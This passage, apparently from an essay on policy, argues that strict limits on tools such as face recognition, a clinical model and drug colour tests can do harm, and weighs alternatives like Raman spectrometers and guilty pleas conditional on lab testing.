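Strict limits can also do harm. Andrew Conlyn's lawyer used face recognition to find a witness, and a rule reserving such software for police would have kept him from clearing his client. In Chanda and colleagues' study, a hospital ban on the model because of its 23 harmful reversals would also have prevented 110 corrections. Miller and colleagues, who are very critical of colour tests, warn that abolishing them could increase errors if officers went back to guessing. Two of the police agencies they surveyed had given up the tests because officers arrested and charged suspects regardless of the result.

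A limit should therefore be judged against what people will do instead. Police could replace colour tests with handheld Raman spectrometers, which identify a substance from its structure. These can cost more than $20,000 each, but a federally funded review found that their costs were comparable to those of colour tests over time. The devices would still make some mistakes, so Miller and colleagues also propose making every guilty plea in a drug case conditional on a later laboratory test, so that defendants could withdraw the plea if the test finds no drugs. Defendants could then accept a quick deal without giving up the chance to be cleared, and nobody would have to predict which harmless powders will cause false positives.
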